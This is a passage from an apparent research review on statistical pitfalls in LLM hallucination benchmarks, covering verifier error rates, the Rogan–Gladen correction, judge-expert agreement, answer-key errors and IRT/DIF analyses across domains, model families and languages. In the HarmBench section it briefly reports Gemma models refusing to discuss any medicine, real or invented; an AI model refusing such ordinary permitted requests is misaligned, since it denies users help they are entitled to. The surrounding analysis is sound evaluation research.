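The observed fabrication rate counts both the fabrications a verifier catches and the true claims it wrongly flags. Suppose a model fabricates 20% of its claims in both health and law, and the verifier catches 90% of fabrications in both. If the verifier passes 95% of true health claims, the observed rate in health is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22%. If it passes only 80% of true law claims, the observed rate in law is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 34%. The benchmark shows a 12-point gap even though the model fabricates at the same rate in both domains.

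This gets worse as models improve, because there are more true claims to flag by mistake. If only 2% of claims were false in both domains, the verifier would flag 7% of health claims and 21% of law claims, and more than nine in ten of the flagged law claims would be true. The same verifier could also hide a real gap between domains. If 26% of health claims and 10% of law claims were false, it would flag 27% in both.

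At least some judges' error rates do vary this much between subjects. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models grade other models' work on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judge saw the question and the model's reasoning, but not its final answer or the answer key, and had to decide whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The table shows how well Google's Gemma 4 31B judged a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The last column applies the formula to a true error rate of 27% in every subject, close to Qwen's actual rate in biology and mathematics.

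| Subject | Wrong answers caught (Se) | Right answers passed (Sp) | Observed error rate if 27% of answers were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 55% | 98% | 17% |
| Mathematics | 75% | 92% | 26% |
| Law | 64% | 85% | 28% |
| Engineering | 92% | 51% | 60% |

With this judge, a model that was equally good at all four subjects would appear to make more than three times as many errors in engineering as in biology. Some of the judge's mistakes may be reasonable, since a judge that rejects bad reasoning is marked wrong if the reasoning happened to end in the right letter. A grader that can see a reference answer has a much easier job and should make fewer mistakes, but they may still be spread unevenly across subjects.

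### Correcting the observed rate

If Se and Sp are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

p = (observed rate + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 method designed for medical screening tests. In the invented example, it gives (0.22 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85 = 20% for health and (0.34 + 0.80 − 1)/0.70 = 20% for law, so the false gap disappears.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted the method to language models used as judges. People label a sample of answers, called a calibration set, and researchers compare these labels with the judge's verdicts to estimate Se and Sp. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' responses, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models tested. However, none of the seven judges examined there was accurate enough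 for the corrected estimate to beat one made by using the same number of human labels to measure the win rate directly.

The correction still works if the calibration and test sets have different shares of wrong answers, but it requires the judge's verdict to depend only on whether the answer is right. This is measurement invariance again, applied to the judge. Once we know whether an answer is right, knowing its domain must not help us predict the verdict.

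Researchers therefore can't use a calibration set from one domain to correct results in another. If those in the invented example had labelled only health claims and applied those error rates to law, they would have estimated the true law rate as (0.34 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85 = 34%. The correction would have widened the false gap from 12 points to 14. Labelling every domain separately requires many labels in total. In one case given by Lee and colleagues, with a judge that catches 70% of wrong answers and passes 90% of right ones, an interval narrower than 10 points takes about 200 labelled answers.

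### When the correction fails

The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that flags true and false claims equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the numerator. With a J of 0.85, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes 1.2 points in the corrected rate. In Fiedler's study, J was 0.14 when Mistral Large judged Gemma 3's law answers, so the same error would become about seven points.

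The formula also returns a negative rate whenever the observed rate is lower than the verifier's false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether pairs of peer reviewers' comments were similar, and set the estimate to zero if fewer than 3.2% of pairs were flagged as similar. That threshold came from 3 false alarms among 94 dissimilar pairs, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from under 1% to 9%. No correction can recover a rate from a judge that flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, the judge flagged nothing in a batch where people had confirmed 23 defects.

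In Fiedler's biology results, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with error rates measured only on Qwen's answers widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49, because the judge had passed 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Calibrating on each model separately produced an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++, an estimator that relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

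So the verifier's errors can depend on the model being graded as well as the domain. This weakens the assumption that rankings within a domain are fair because the same grader scores every model.

### What audits of hallucination benchmarks found

Two of the benchmarks that report results by domain have compared some of their verifiers' rulings with people's.

| Benchmark and field | Rulings checked | Agreement with people |
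|---|---|---|
| HALOGEN, summaries | 100 | 91% |
| HALOGEN, simplified texts | 100 | 92% |
| HALOGEN, impossible historical meetings | 100 | 83% |
| *HalluHard*, research | about 120 | 97.0% on references, 87.9% on content |
| *HalluHard*, law | 100 | 94% on references, 86% on content |

These figures look reassuring, but a single agreement rate isn't enough to correct a hallucination rate, because it doesn't separate missed fabrications from false alarms. Suppose that a model has a hallucination score of 3% for summaries. If the verifier was wrong about 9% of the model's claims, as it was in the audit, at most 3 points of that can be false alarms, since it flagged only 3% of claims in total. The other 6 points or more must be fabrications that it missed. The true rate would then be somewhere between 6% and 12%, or two to four times the reported score. (The verifier may make fewer mistakes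 on a strong model's summaries than it did in the audit, which would narrow the difference.)

Ravichander and colleagues audited only the verifiers that use a language model. They did not audit their lookups of code packages, or of citations in Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers. Lookups also produce errors. Programs import some packages under a different name from the one in the index (opencv-python is imported as cv2), so a script that doesn't allow for this will reject real packages. A package name that a model invented passes if somebody has since registered it. A citation with a real title passes even if the paper does not support the claim, a problem that Ravichander and colleagues left to future work.

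For the research audit in *HalluHard*, two postgraduates independently extracted and checked the claims in ten responses. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of content rulings, so the judge's 87.9% is not far below what another person would achieve. Most disagreements, including those between the two people, were about how closely a claim has to follow the wording of its source. The law audit's method was weaker because one person reviewed rulings the judge had already made, and knowing the verdict may have made agreement more likely.

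No comparable check exists for medicine or coding. Claude Opus 4.5 without web search had a hallucination rate of 45% in law and 86% in medicine. If the judge was wrong about 14% of claims in each domain, as the audit suggests for law, the true rates would be between 31% and 59% in law and between 72% and nearly 100% in medicine. Judging errors of that size can't explain the whole difference, because a gap of at least 13 points would remain, but they could easily explain a 10-point difference between two domains.

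### What the checker is able to see

Many fact-checking programs never open the source. SAFE, a widely used one, splits a response into claims, runs a series of web searches for each and decides from the snippets on the results page. This works for facts that an encyclopedia states in one sentence, but when the evidence is in a table or footnote inside a paper, the program may reject a true claim for lack of support. In the research audit, SAFE agreed with people on 81.8% of content rulings, about 6 points less than *HalluHard*'s judge, which fetches full texts. Missing context accounted for half of the cases that SAFE got wrong and the other judge got right. In one of them, a physics review discussed the effect that the claim described, but the snippets showed only that the review existed.

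A gap of 6 points on some 120 claims is only about seven claims. Still, the mechanism would create a gap between domains by lowering specificity most in technical fields and least in fields that encyclopedias cover well. Full-text checkers have a milder version of the problem. For example, *HalluHard*'s judge searches at most five times per claim and keeps roughly 1,500 words of what it finds.

Reference sources also cover some fields better than others. Suppose an index contains 98% of the real papers in one field and 85% in another, and a model invents 20% of its references in both. A verifier that treats every missing paper as invented will report invention rates of 22% and 32%, respectively. Such errors can be large, as with Naser's matching rule, which probably rejected many real papers.

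*HalluHard*'s law audit found the same problem with court decisions. When the judge wrongly rejected a legal reference, it was most often because the search had not returned enough evidence. In one case, the judge found a free copy of a 2003 appeal court opinion but ruled the citation a hallucination because it could not confirm the volume and page numbers, which a human reviewer found were correct. A legal citation may contain a reporter volume, a first page, a pinpoint page, a court and a year, and the judge's instructions require all of them to match. The same strictness affects research papers, where the judge rejected one reference because the article ended on page 645, not 644.

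Under the instructions, the judge counts a claim as a hallucination if it can't find a record of the source, but not if it finds the page and can't open it because of a block or a timeout. A field with poorly indexed sources will therefore look worse than one whose sources are online but behind access barriers, even if the judge can confirm equally few claims in both.

Verifiers also differ in what they check. In *DAHL*, Seo, Lim and colleagues (2024) asked models 8,573 questions based on biomedical papers, split the responses into claims and used a search-based model to judge each claim true or false. About 6% of GPT-4o's claims were false. In *HalluHard*'s medical domain, where a claim must also cite a source that supports it, the newer GPT-5.2-thinking had a hallucination rate of 74% without web search. The questions also differ, but a true claim with a bad citation would count as an error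 only in *HalluHard*.

### Grading rules that differ by type of answer

Short answers avoid most of these problems because the grader can compare them with a reference answer. The grading rules can still be stricter in some fields. For example, AA-Omniscience requires exact section and version numbers, so an answer of "1.5" for version 1.5.0 counts as incorrect, even though the grading instructions describe it as "correct but incomplete". A quantity given with too little precision, by contrast, counts as partially correct.

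The distinction matters because the benchmark's hallucination rate counts incorrect answers, but not partially correct ones, as hallucinations. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions and gives 500 correct answers, 300 wrong ones and 100 that are right but too coarse, and abstains on the other 100. If the coarse answers are quantities, they count as partially correct and the hallucination rate is 300/500, or 60%. If they are version numbers, they count as incorrect and the rate is 400/500, or 80%.

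A strict grading rule may be right for a particular field. In law, neighbouring sections of a statute can deal with entirely different matters, whereas in finance a profit of 100.2 million is much the same as one of 100 million. But if the rule causes a gap in scores between fields, that gap reflects what each field accepts as an answer, not a greater tendency to make things up.

The instructions are also inconsistent about quantities. They require a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference, yet accept a height of 1.75 m when the reference is 1.73 m. They count "100.2 million" as correct when the reference is 100 million, but "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the reference is 28 million. These examples give the grader no consistent rule to follow. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders more than three other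 models did, but they don't report an agreement rate, overall or by domain. Without one, nobody can apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to their results.

### Counting claims or whole responses

Hallucination rates are much higher when counted per response than per claim, as in the comparison of legal tools with clinical notes. If 5% of claims are false and errors are independent, about 40% of ten-claim responses (1 − 0.95¹⁰) contain at least one false claim.

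Researchers can't convert a claim-level error rate into a response-level rate, or the reverse, without knowing how the errors cluster. For example, if 100 responses of ten claims each contain 50 false claims, the claim-level rate is 5%. The response-level rate is also 5% if all the false claims are in five responses, but it is 50% if they are spread across 50 responses.

*HalluHard* counts whole responses in coding and single claims elsewhere. This is reasonable, because a program may define a function in one place and call it in another, and a checker that searches the web for the call alone will find nothing and wrongly report the function as invented. But the *HalluHard* judge also stops checking for each type of error (installation, import or function call) once it finds one. Its verdicts therefore don't show how many errors a response contains, and a claim-level rate for coding would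 require a new round of judging.

Counting responses with at least one flagged claim also increases the effect of the checker's false alarms. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of true claims, and these mistakes are independent, it will flag about 40% of error-free responses with ten claims. Domains with longer answers would therefore look worse even if the model and the checker were equally accurate in every domain.

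Two benchmarks that count claims can give different rates for the same responses. Suppose a model gives one response with two claims, one of them false, and another with eighteen claims, all true. Pooling the claims, as HalluHard does, gives a rate of 1/20, or 5%. Averaging the two responses' rates, as HALOGEN and DAHL do, gives 25%. The second method gives more weight to short responses, so a domain where models write little may get a very different rate.

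The rules for extracting claims also affect what a hallucination rate measures. *HalluHard*'s extractor takes only claims that come with a citation, so the rate excludes uncited falsehoods. The extractor did well on cited claims in the research audit. Only one of the 128 claims it found should have been left out, and it missed none that both people had found. Seo and colleagues compared the number of claims that GPT-4o extracted from 99 responses with the number a person extracted, and found no significant difference. That is weaker evidence, because two lists of the same length can contain different claims.

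The measured accuracy of a hallucination detector depends on whether the reference marks characters, words, names or whole sentences. Belikova and Rykov give an example in which the same highlighted passage scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on the unit.

### Errors in the answer key

A wrong answer key makes the grader reject true answers, as a verifier with low specificity does. The resulting error can be large when a benchmark counts wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly. Suppose a model knows 90% of the answers in two domains, abstains on the rest and never fabricates. If the key is wrong for 2% of the questions in one domain, the grader will mark 1.8 true answers per 100 questions as wrong. With the 10 abstentions, that makes 11.8 questions not counted as correct, so the apparent hallucination rate is 1.8/11.8, or 15%. If the key is wrong for 10% of the questions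 in the other domain, the rate is 9/19, or 47%.

Two Gemini 4 models have a low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, 4%, which limits how many of their true answers a faulty key or grader could have marked incorrect. Answers marked incorrect, rightly or wrongly, make up at most 4% of the 6,000 questions. That still allows up to 240 misgraded answers for each model, enough to badly distort the results for one domain if most of them were in it.

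Item response theory offers a way to find suspect keys without rereading every question. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a version with four parameters:

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

P is the chance that a model's answer matches the key, c is the lower limit of P for weak models, which may match the key by guessing, and d is the upper limit for very strong ones. Stronger models match the key more often on a sound item, where d is close to 1, and less often when the key is wrong. Land and Bikel fitted each item's curve once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, then ranked the items by how much better the curve with d at 0 fitted.

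One audit covered 114 models and almost 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled. Some errors came from automatic labelling rules, and others had been copied unchanged into later benchmarks from older datasets, including MMLU-Pro. Other flagged items had no single best answer.

However, the 95% is measured against labels that GPT-5.4 assigned after weighing the judgments of several strong models. The method assumes that strong models are right when they disagree with the key, and its test partly relies on the same assumption. A misconception that strong models share could therefore look like a faulty key. For GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, Land and Bikel treated the key as correct because checking it takes specialist knowledge. Key errors are thus hardest to confirm in the specialised fields where confirming them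 matters most for domain comparisons.

Land and Bikel also cite Gema and colleagues, who re-examined MMLU's answers for a revised set called MMLU-Redux and found enough errors to change the ranking of models. When measuring a gap between domains, the overall share of wrong answer keys matters less than how that share differs between subjects. If it were the same in every subject, a model equally accurate in two subjects would lose the same number of points in each.

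### Model judges and specialists

Most claims in law or medicine have no answer key, so the best available standard is a specialist's opinion. Studies measure how well judging models match specialists in different ways, which makes fields hard to compare. In medicine, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found simple agreement rates of 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. In law, researchers more often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

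Raw agreement and kappa can give very different impressions. If an expert and a judge each approve 90% of claims at random, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them, with a kappa of 0. An agreement rate of 83% may therefore be strong in a field where half the claims are false, but barely better than chance in one where a tenth are.

Agreement seems to depend more on the type of judgment than on the field. In medicine, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 82% to 93% on structured tasks such as extracting information from records. On complex reasoning, models agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) found a similar pattern in law. When legal experts rated how satisfied the parties to a dispute would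 be, their kappa with each other was only 0.34, and the models' kappas with the experts ranged from 0.23 to 0.36. On the risk of litigation, the experts' kappa was 0.61, and the models' kappas were again close to the experts'. A smaller study, *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), found mostly fair agreement (kappas of 0.2 to 0.4) between models and one expert on whether extracts explained a human rights ruling, but its estimates are unreliable because it used only 30 documents.

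On some research tasks, newer model judges now agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas, and their scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.57. GPT-6 Astra's correlation with the experts was 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B. Agreement was lowest on soundness, the quality closest to factual correctness, for both experts and models. Soundness was also the only quality on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other.

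A judging model's good record in one field is weak evidence that it will do well in another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judging models on three benchmarks, and some moved by as many as 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks. Some judges also gave very consistent verdicts on repeated runs while favouring answers in a particular position, so consistency doesn't show that a judge is accurate.

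Where specialists disagree, Se and Sp depend on whose opinion counts as the truth. One medical judge in the healthcare review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. If a benchmark validated its law judge against any one expert and its health judge against the majority, the judges would appear to differ by 32 points even if they were equally good.

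## Statistical analyses of item-by-item model responses

A graded benchmark produces a table with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell. Most published results are averages from such tables. In 2026, several research groups analysed the full tables instead, fitting IRT models or testing items for DIF. No published study appears to have done this for a hallucination benchmark with several domains. The closest studies cover general knowledge, translated questions, refusals of harmful requests and truthfulness.

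### What makes questions hard in different subjects

Paquin and Jain's audit of MMLU comes closest to testing across domains. They compared 3,153 questions from 19 scientific and technical subjects with 10,889 questions from 38 other subjects, and asked whether the same nine properties of a question's text predict its difficulty in both groups.

The evidence that the two groups follow different rules is very strong if every question counts as an independent observation (p = 2 × 10⁻²⁵). But questions within a subject share topics, sources and formats, so Paquin and Jain consider the effective sample closer to 57 subjects than to 14,042 questions. Allowing for this raised the p-value to .0009, and a resampling test suited to so few subjects raised it to .060, just above the usual cut-off.

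Only one of the nine properties, the share of named entities, had a reliably different relationship to difficulty in the two groups (p = .014 after correction for testing nine properties). In the scientific subjects, difficulty rose by 0.14 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in this share, compared with 0.001 in the other subjects. Paquin and Jain think that names in a scientific question add conditions the model has to reason about, while names elsewhere give it cues for recalling the answer. This explanation is plausible, but the regression does not test it.

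The nine properties together explain only 3.6% of the variation in difficulty. A language-processing model given each question and its answer options could predict about 13%, and so could a formula based only on the subject. Most of what makes an MMLU question hard is therefore not visible in its text, and matching law and health questions on length, syntax and the number of names would not make them equally hard.

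Paquin and Jain also checked that their test doesn't produce a positive result for every pair of large question sets. They applied it to the two sources of HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the best ending for a passage, and found no significant difference between them in how properties of the opening text predicted difficulty (p = .89).

### One ability or several

Researchers can also test whether models that do well in one subject do well in the others. Paquin and Jain fitted an item response theory (IRT) model that gave each language model two traits, one for the scientific subjects and one for the rest. The two traits correlated at 0.965. In a simpler check that compared scores on equal numbers of questions and corrected them for noise, the correlation was 0.977.

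They conclude that MMLU doesn't measure a single interchangeable ability. To test this, they hid 5% of the responses, fitted a one-trait and a two-trait model to the rest, and compared how well each predicted the hidden responses. The two-trait model did significantly better, so the conclusion is statistically right, but the second trait adds very little. Across the 703,696 hidden responses, it raised the probability given to the actual response by an average of only about 0.03%.

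The practical drawback of using one overall score is also hard to separate from chance. Of the 50 best models by overall score, 11 (22%) were not among the 50 best in the scientific subjects. Randomly chosen groups of 19 subjects displaced about as many (22.4%), so the difference is not specific to science. A few models have distinctive profiles. Qwen2-72B, for example, was 0.88 standard deviations stronger in the scientific subjects than in the others, and Paquin and Jain found the same tendency in other models tuned for reasoning.

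Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) reached a similar result on much harder questions in a smaller study, *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*. They tested 29 models on part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions in eight domains. They started with 513 text-only multiple-choice questions and dropped the 85 that every model got wrong, leaving 428.

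If the domains measured different abilities, questions from the same domain should have similar patterns of right and wrong answers across models. Sharma and colleagues found that the domain labels explained 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns. For comparison, they simulated 29 models that each had a single ability. In these simulations, the labels explained 3.1% on average by chance, and more than 4.2% in only one simulation in twenty. The observed 3.5% is therefore well within the range that a single ability would produce.

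In further simulations, the methods detected clearly distinct abilities but did not reliably detect small differences between domains. The models' actual rankings varied across domains somewhat more than a single ability predicts. The models answered only 17% of the questions correctly on average, so lucky guesses probably made up a good part of the right answers and obscured any differences between domains. Precision was worst for the strongest models, which buyers most want to compare.

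These correlations reflect how the models rank against each other, so they could be just as high if every model knew far less in one group of subjects. Sharma and colleagues estimated a median difficulty of 1.65 for engineering questions and about 0.10 for computer science questions. However, their formula gave each model a single ability across all domains, so it treated any gap in knowledge that the models shared as a difference in question difficulty.

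### Items that favour particular model families

Even with a single dominant ability, individual questions can favour one family of models. Paquin and Jain tested for this with the Mantel–Haenszel procedure, using 319 Llama models as the reference group. They sorted all models into ten ability bands and compared Llama with three other families within each band.

| Family compared with Llama | Items with weak or strong DIF |
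|---|---|
| Yi | 30.2% |
| Mixtral | 42.9% |
| Solar | 44.9% |

These shares are far above the 3 of 31 items that Briggs flagged in a mathematics test for students. Only 4,714 MMLU questions, about a third of the benchmark, showed no DIF for any of the three families. Some of the models are near-copies of each other, which makes a gap between two families look more certain than it is and may explain part of the difference from human tests.

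DIF was also 7 to 8 percentage points more common in the scientific subjects than elsewhere for all three families. This is the closest published result to a comparison of DIF between domains, and it has at least two explanations. The scientific questions may contain more quirks that suit one family's training data, or the families may differ slightly in scientific ability, which matching on overall ability doesn't remove.

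The second explanation is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose 80% of a benchmark's questions test recall and 20% test mathematics. Models in family A answer 70% of the recall questions and 90% of the mathematics questions correctly, while models in family B answer 76% and 66% correctly. Both families score 74% overall, so an analyst who matches on the total treats them as equally able. Family A then appears to have an unexplained advantage of 24 points on every mathematics question, and family B an advantage of 6 points on every recall question, even though no question is faulty. The apparent DIF is larger in the smaller set of questions because that set contributes less to the total. In MMLU, scientific subjects are the smaller set, making up only 22% of the benchmark.

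Paquin and Jain repeated the analysis, matching the models on the 4,714 questions without DIF, and the excess in scientific subjects remained. They don't report matching on scientific ability alone, which would have helped decide between the two explanations.

### Near-tied models

DIF matters to someone choosing a model if it changes the rankings. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested this on five benchmarks, with responses from 1,823 to 5,000 models per benchmark. They compared five model families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral (including Mixtral) and Phi.

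They allowed for several abilities from the start. In their formula, the log-odds that model m answers item i correctly are

η_im + b_i + δ_if.

Here η_im is the match between the model's abilities and those the item requires, b_i is the item's easiness, and δ_if is the remaining advantage or disadvantage for the model's family f. The first term had between 8 and 128 dimensions, and Zheng and Yang estimated it without the family labels. They measured an item's DIF as the difference between its largest and smallest δ.

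They built a shorter version of each benchmark by keeping the half of the items with the least DIF within each subject and easiness band. They weighted these items so that every subject and band counted as much as before. For example, if 20 of 40 items remained in a band, each counted double. To avoid choosing items and ranking models with the same data, they split the models into two halves by owner, used one half of the models to choose items and scored the other half, then swapped the two.

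The overall rankings hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which measures how many pairs of models keep their order, was 0.900 to 0.948 between the full and low-DIF rankings. But many pairs from different families that had been within one percentage point swapped places. Halving a benchmark will reorder some close pairs anyway, so Zheng and Yang also drew 1,000 random subsets with the same length and mix of items.

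| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Swapped on low-DIF items | Swapped on random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

If the order of two models on the low-DIF items were unrelated to their order on the full benchmark, half of the pairs would swap. In MMLU-Pro, 47% of near-tied pairs swapped, so their order on the full benchmark barely predicts their order on the low-DIF items. WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell which noun a pronoun refers to, showed no effect beyond chance.

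Family differences account for only part of the swapping. Near-tied models from the same family also swapped ranks more often on low-DIF items than on random items, by about 10 percentage points in the four benchmarks that showed an effect. Choosing low-DIF items must therefore also change something else about the test. The increase was 7 to 18 points larger for models from different families than for models from the same family.

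Each model family did better on the low-DIF items of some of the five benchmarks and worse on those of others, so the results don't suggest that benchmarks generally favour any one developer's models.

The items with high DIF also have no obvious features in common. Zheng and Yang paired 250 of them with similar items that had little DIF, and had two language models label the content of both sets without information about which set each item came from. None of the ten yes-or-no features they tested, such as whether an item involves space or time, reliably distinguished the sets. But the DIF was partly reproducible. Between 32% and 39% of the items in the top fifth for DIF in one half of the models were also in the top fifth in the other half, compared with 20% expected by chance.

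The cause is unclear because Zheng and Yang inferred families from the models' names, and families grouped this way could differ in design, training data or the habits of the people who uploaded the models. They also caution that items with low DIF don't make a better test. Whatever the cause, the result means that a lead of less than a point over a model from another family gives a buyer only weak evidence that the model is better, both within a domain and overall.

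### The same questions in several languages

Groups of questions are easier to compare across languages than across domains, because a translated benchmark has the same items in every language, while law and health questions have none in common. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) used 400 MMLU questions in seven languages and 250 school-level mathematics problems in eleven. About 100 models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, answered each set.

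They fitted a separate IRT model for each language and, for MMLU, also for each of six domains. They put the languages on one scale by anchoring on the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks changed least between languages. They then tested whether each remaining item was unusually hard or easy compared with its English version.

On average, 31.8% of the tested MMLU items showed differential item functioning (DIF), with rates ranging from 21% to 69% across languages and highest in Swahili. The average was 48.3% in the mathematics set. Across both benchmarks, changing the language of a flagged item altered the chance of a correct answer by about 38 percentage points for a model that started with an even chance.

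The difficulty rankings of science and medical questions were also more stable across languages. Their average correlation between pairs of languages was 0.59, compared with 0.49 for business, the humanities, the social sciences and other subjects. Dhar and colleagues suggest that mathematical and factual content depends less on language. The difference appeared with all three IRT formulas they tried, but each domain had only about 67 questions, and four of the seven languages were European.

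A domain gap measured in English may not hold in another language, because translation affects some domains more than others. As with domains, the responses can't show how much of a language's lower score comes from the models and how much from the questions. A translation effect that was the same for every item would shift the anchor items too, so it would look like a difference in the models' ability.

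### When mixed behaviours look like DIF

The clearest case of DIF that depends on the matching score comes from HarmBench, a safety benchmark that measures behaviour rather than knowledge. It tests whether models refuse harmful requests, which it divides into seven kinds of harm. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed 398 of its items in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, using results from 81 models.

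Refusal didn't behave like a single trait. On data not used to fit it, the best formula with one trait gave the actual response a typical probability of 72%, compared with 77% for a formula with three traits. The three traits were refusing direct requests, refusing requests set in a longer scenario, and declining to reproduce copyrighted text. The first two correlated at 0.785, but the copyright trait correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on what the model memorised, and much less on whether it detects that a request is harmful.

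Seven traits, one for each kind of harm, predicted about as well as three. Excluding copyright, most correlations between kinds of harm were between 0.65 and 0.85, well below the 0.965 between subjects in MMLU. The two studies used different models and methods, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that a model's behavior may vary more across domains than its knowledge does, and a fabrication rate depends on both.

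Stewart and colleagues then compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They matched the models first on their overall refusal score and then on narrower scores for each type of request or kind of harm. They set the threshold for flagging an item by simulating 5,000 sets of responses without DIF.

| Models matched on | Items flagged by Mantel–Haenszel | Items flagged by logistic regression |
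|---|---|---|
| Overall refusal | 13 | 17 |
| Three types of request | 1 | 2 |
| Seven kinds of harm | 2 | 5 |

Nearly all of the flags disappeared once the matching score measured the same behaviour as the item. Most of the original flags may therefore have appeared because the original score combined behaviours that don't rise and fall together, as in the invented mathematics example.

Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the drop may have another cause. Matching models on a narrow score can hide a real difference between developers. If one company had trained its models to be especially strict about cybercrime, those models would have high cybercrime scores, and matching on these scores would remove the difference the analyst was looking for. Similarly, an analyst who matched models on their caution about medicines would find nothing unusual about the Gemma models that refused to discuss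 any medicine, real or invented.

The choice of matching score depends on the purpose. Matching on a broad score can make a difference in ability look like a fault in the items, while matching on a narrow one can hide a difference in behaviour. Zheng and Yang partly address the first problem, because they allowed for up to 128 dimensions and still found family effects that recurred in separate groups of models. They concede that some differences in ability may remain.

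HarmBench also provides a real example of impact without DIF. Models available only through their developers passed 78% of the items on average, and models with published weights passed 51%. After matching the two groups on refusal, Stewart and colleagues flagged no items.

### Truthfulness as a trait

The studies so far concern correct answers and refusals. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which covers eight safety benchmarks and 192 models, comes closest to studying fabrication. The researchers estimated each model's trait separately on each benchmark, then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results to find which benchmarks ranked the models similarly.

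They settled on three factors, which explain 77% of the variation between models. One is strictness in refusing requests, and another is how models respond to certain kinds of harmful content. The third, which they call truthfulness, is defined by two benchmarks, TruthfulQA (questions built around common misconceptions) and Do-Not-Answer (prompts that a responsible model should decline).

Truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost uncorrelated (0.01). A buyer therefore can't assume that a model that readily refuses harmful requests will also avoid false statements. This fits the distinction between declining to answer because the answer could be dangerous and declining because the model doesn't know it.

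The evidence for the truthfulness factor is weaker than its name suggests. The models' traits on its two benchmarks correlate at about 0.52, so they share only about a quarter of their variation. One of the benchmarks doesn't test truthfulness, and it isn't obvious why it is grouped with the other. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe their factor names as summaries of the statistical pattern, not as validated traits.

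The number of factors is also unsettled. Some statistical criteria favour three factors and others favour two, though all reject a single safety trait. Although the correlation between the factors is near zero, some individual benchmarks are more strongly correlated. For example, a benchmark of harmful requests in unusual literary styles, which belongs to the refusal factor, had a correlation of −0.56 with TruthfulQA.

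TruthfulQA results are noisy as well. The researchers graded TruthfulQA answers with a program that measures their similarity to reference answers. When they asked the same models the same questions again, a median of 25% of the scores changed, compared with 2.8% for Do-Not-Answer.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a single truthfulness factor to all 817 TruthfulQA questions. They don't report whether it works the same way for health, law or any other domain, and nobody else appears to have tested this. The factor could combine separate tendencies to repeat medical and legal misconceptions, just as the overall HarmBench score combines different kinds of refusal. Even if the factor worked the same way in every domain, TruthfulQA scores would be weak evidence about whether a model invents court cases or references, because the questions test whether it repeats common misconceptions.

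Several researchers have called for work that would make such tests possible. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes building collections of items that measure abilities and also dispositions, such as whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that benchmark developers should publish every model's result on every item, because IRT and factor analysis cannot be run on averages. The 600 public AA-Omniscience questions would allow a first test of a hallucination benchmark, but with about 100 questions per domain, the test could detect only large effects.

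### Few models, many of them related

Psychometricians developed item response theory (IRT) for exams taken by thousands of independent test-takers. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks usually have far fewer test-takers and far more items. The models' abilities may also be skewed or clustered, whereas standard methods often assume a normal distribution. Zheng and Yang cite this work as evidence that the usual estimates can be unreliable under these conditions.

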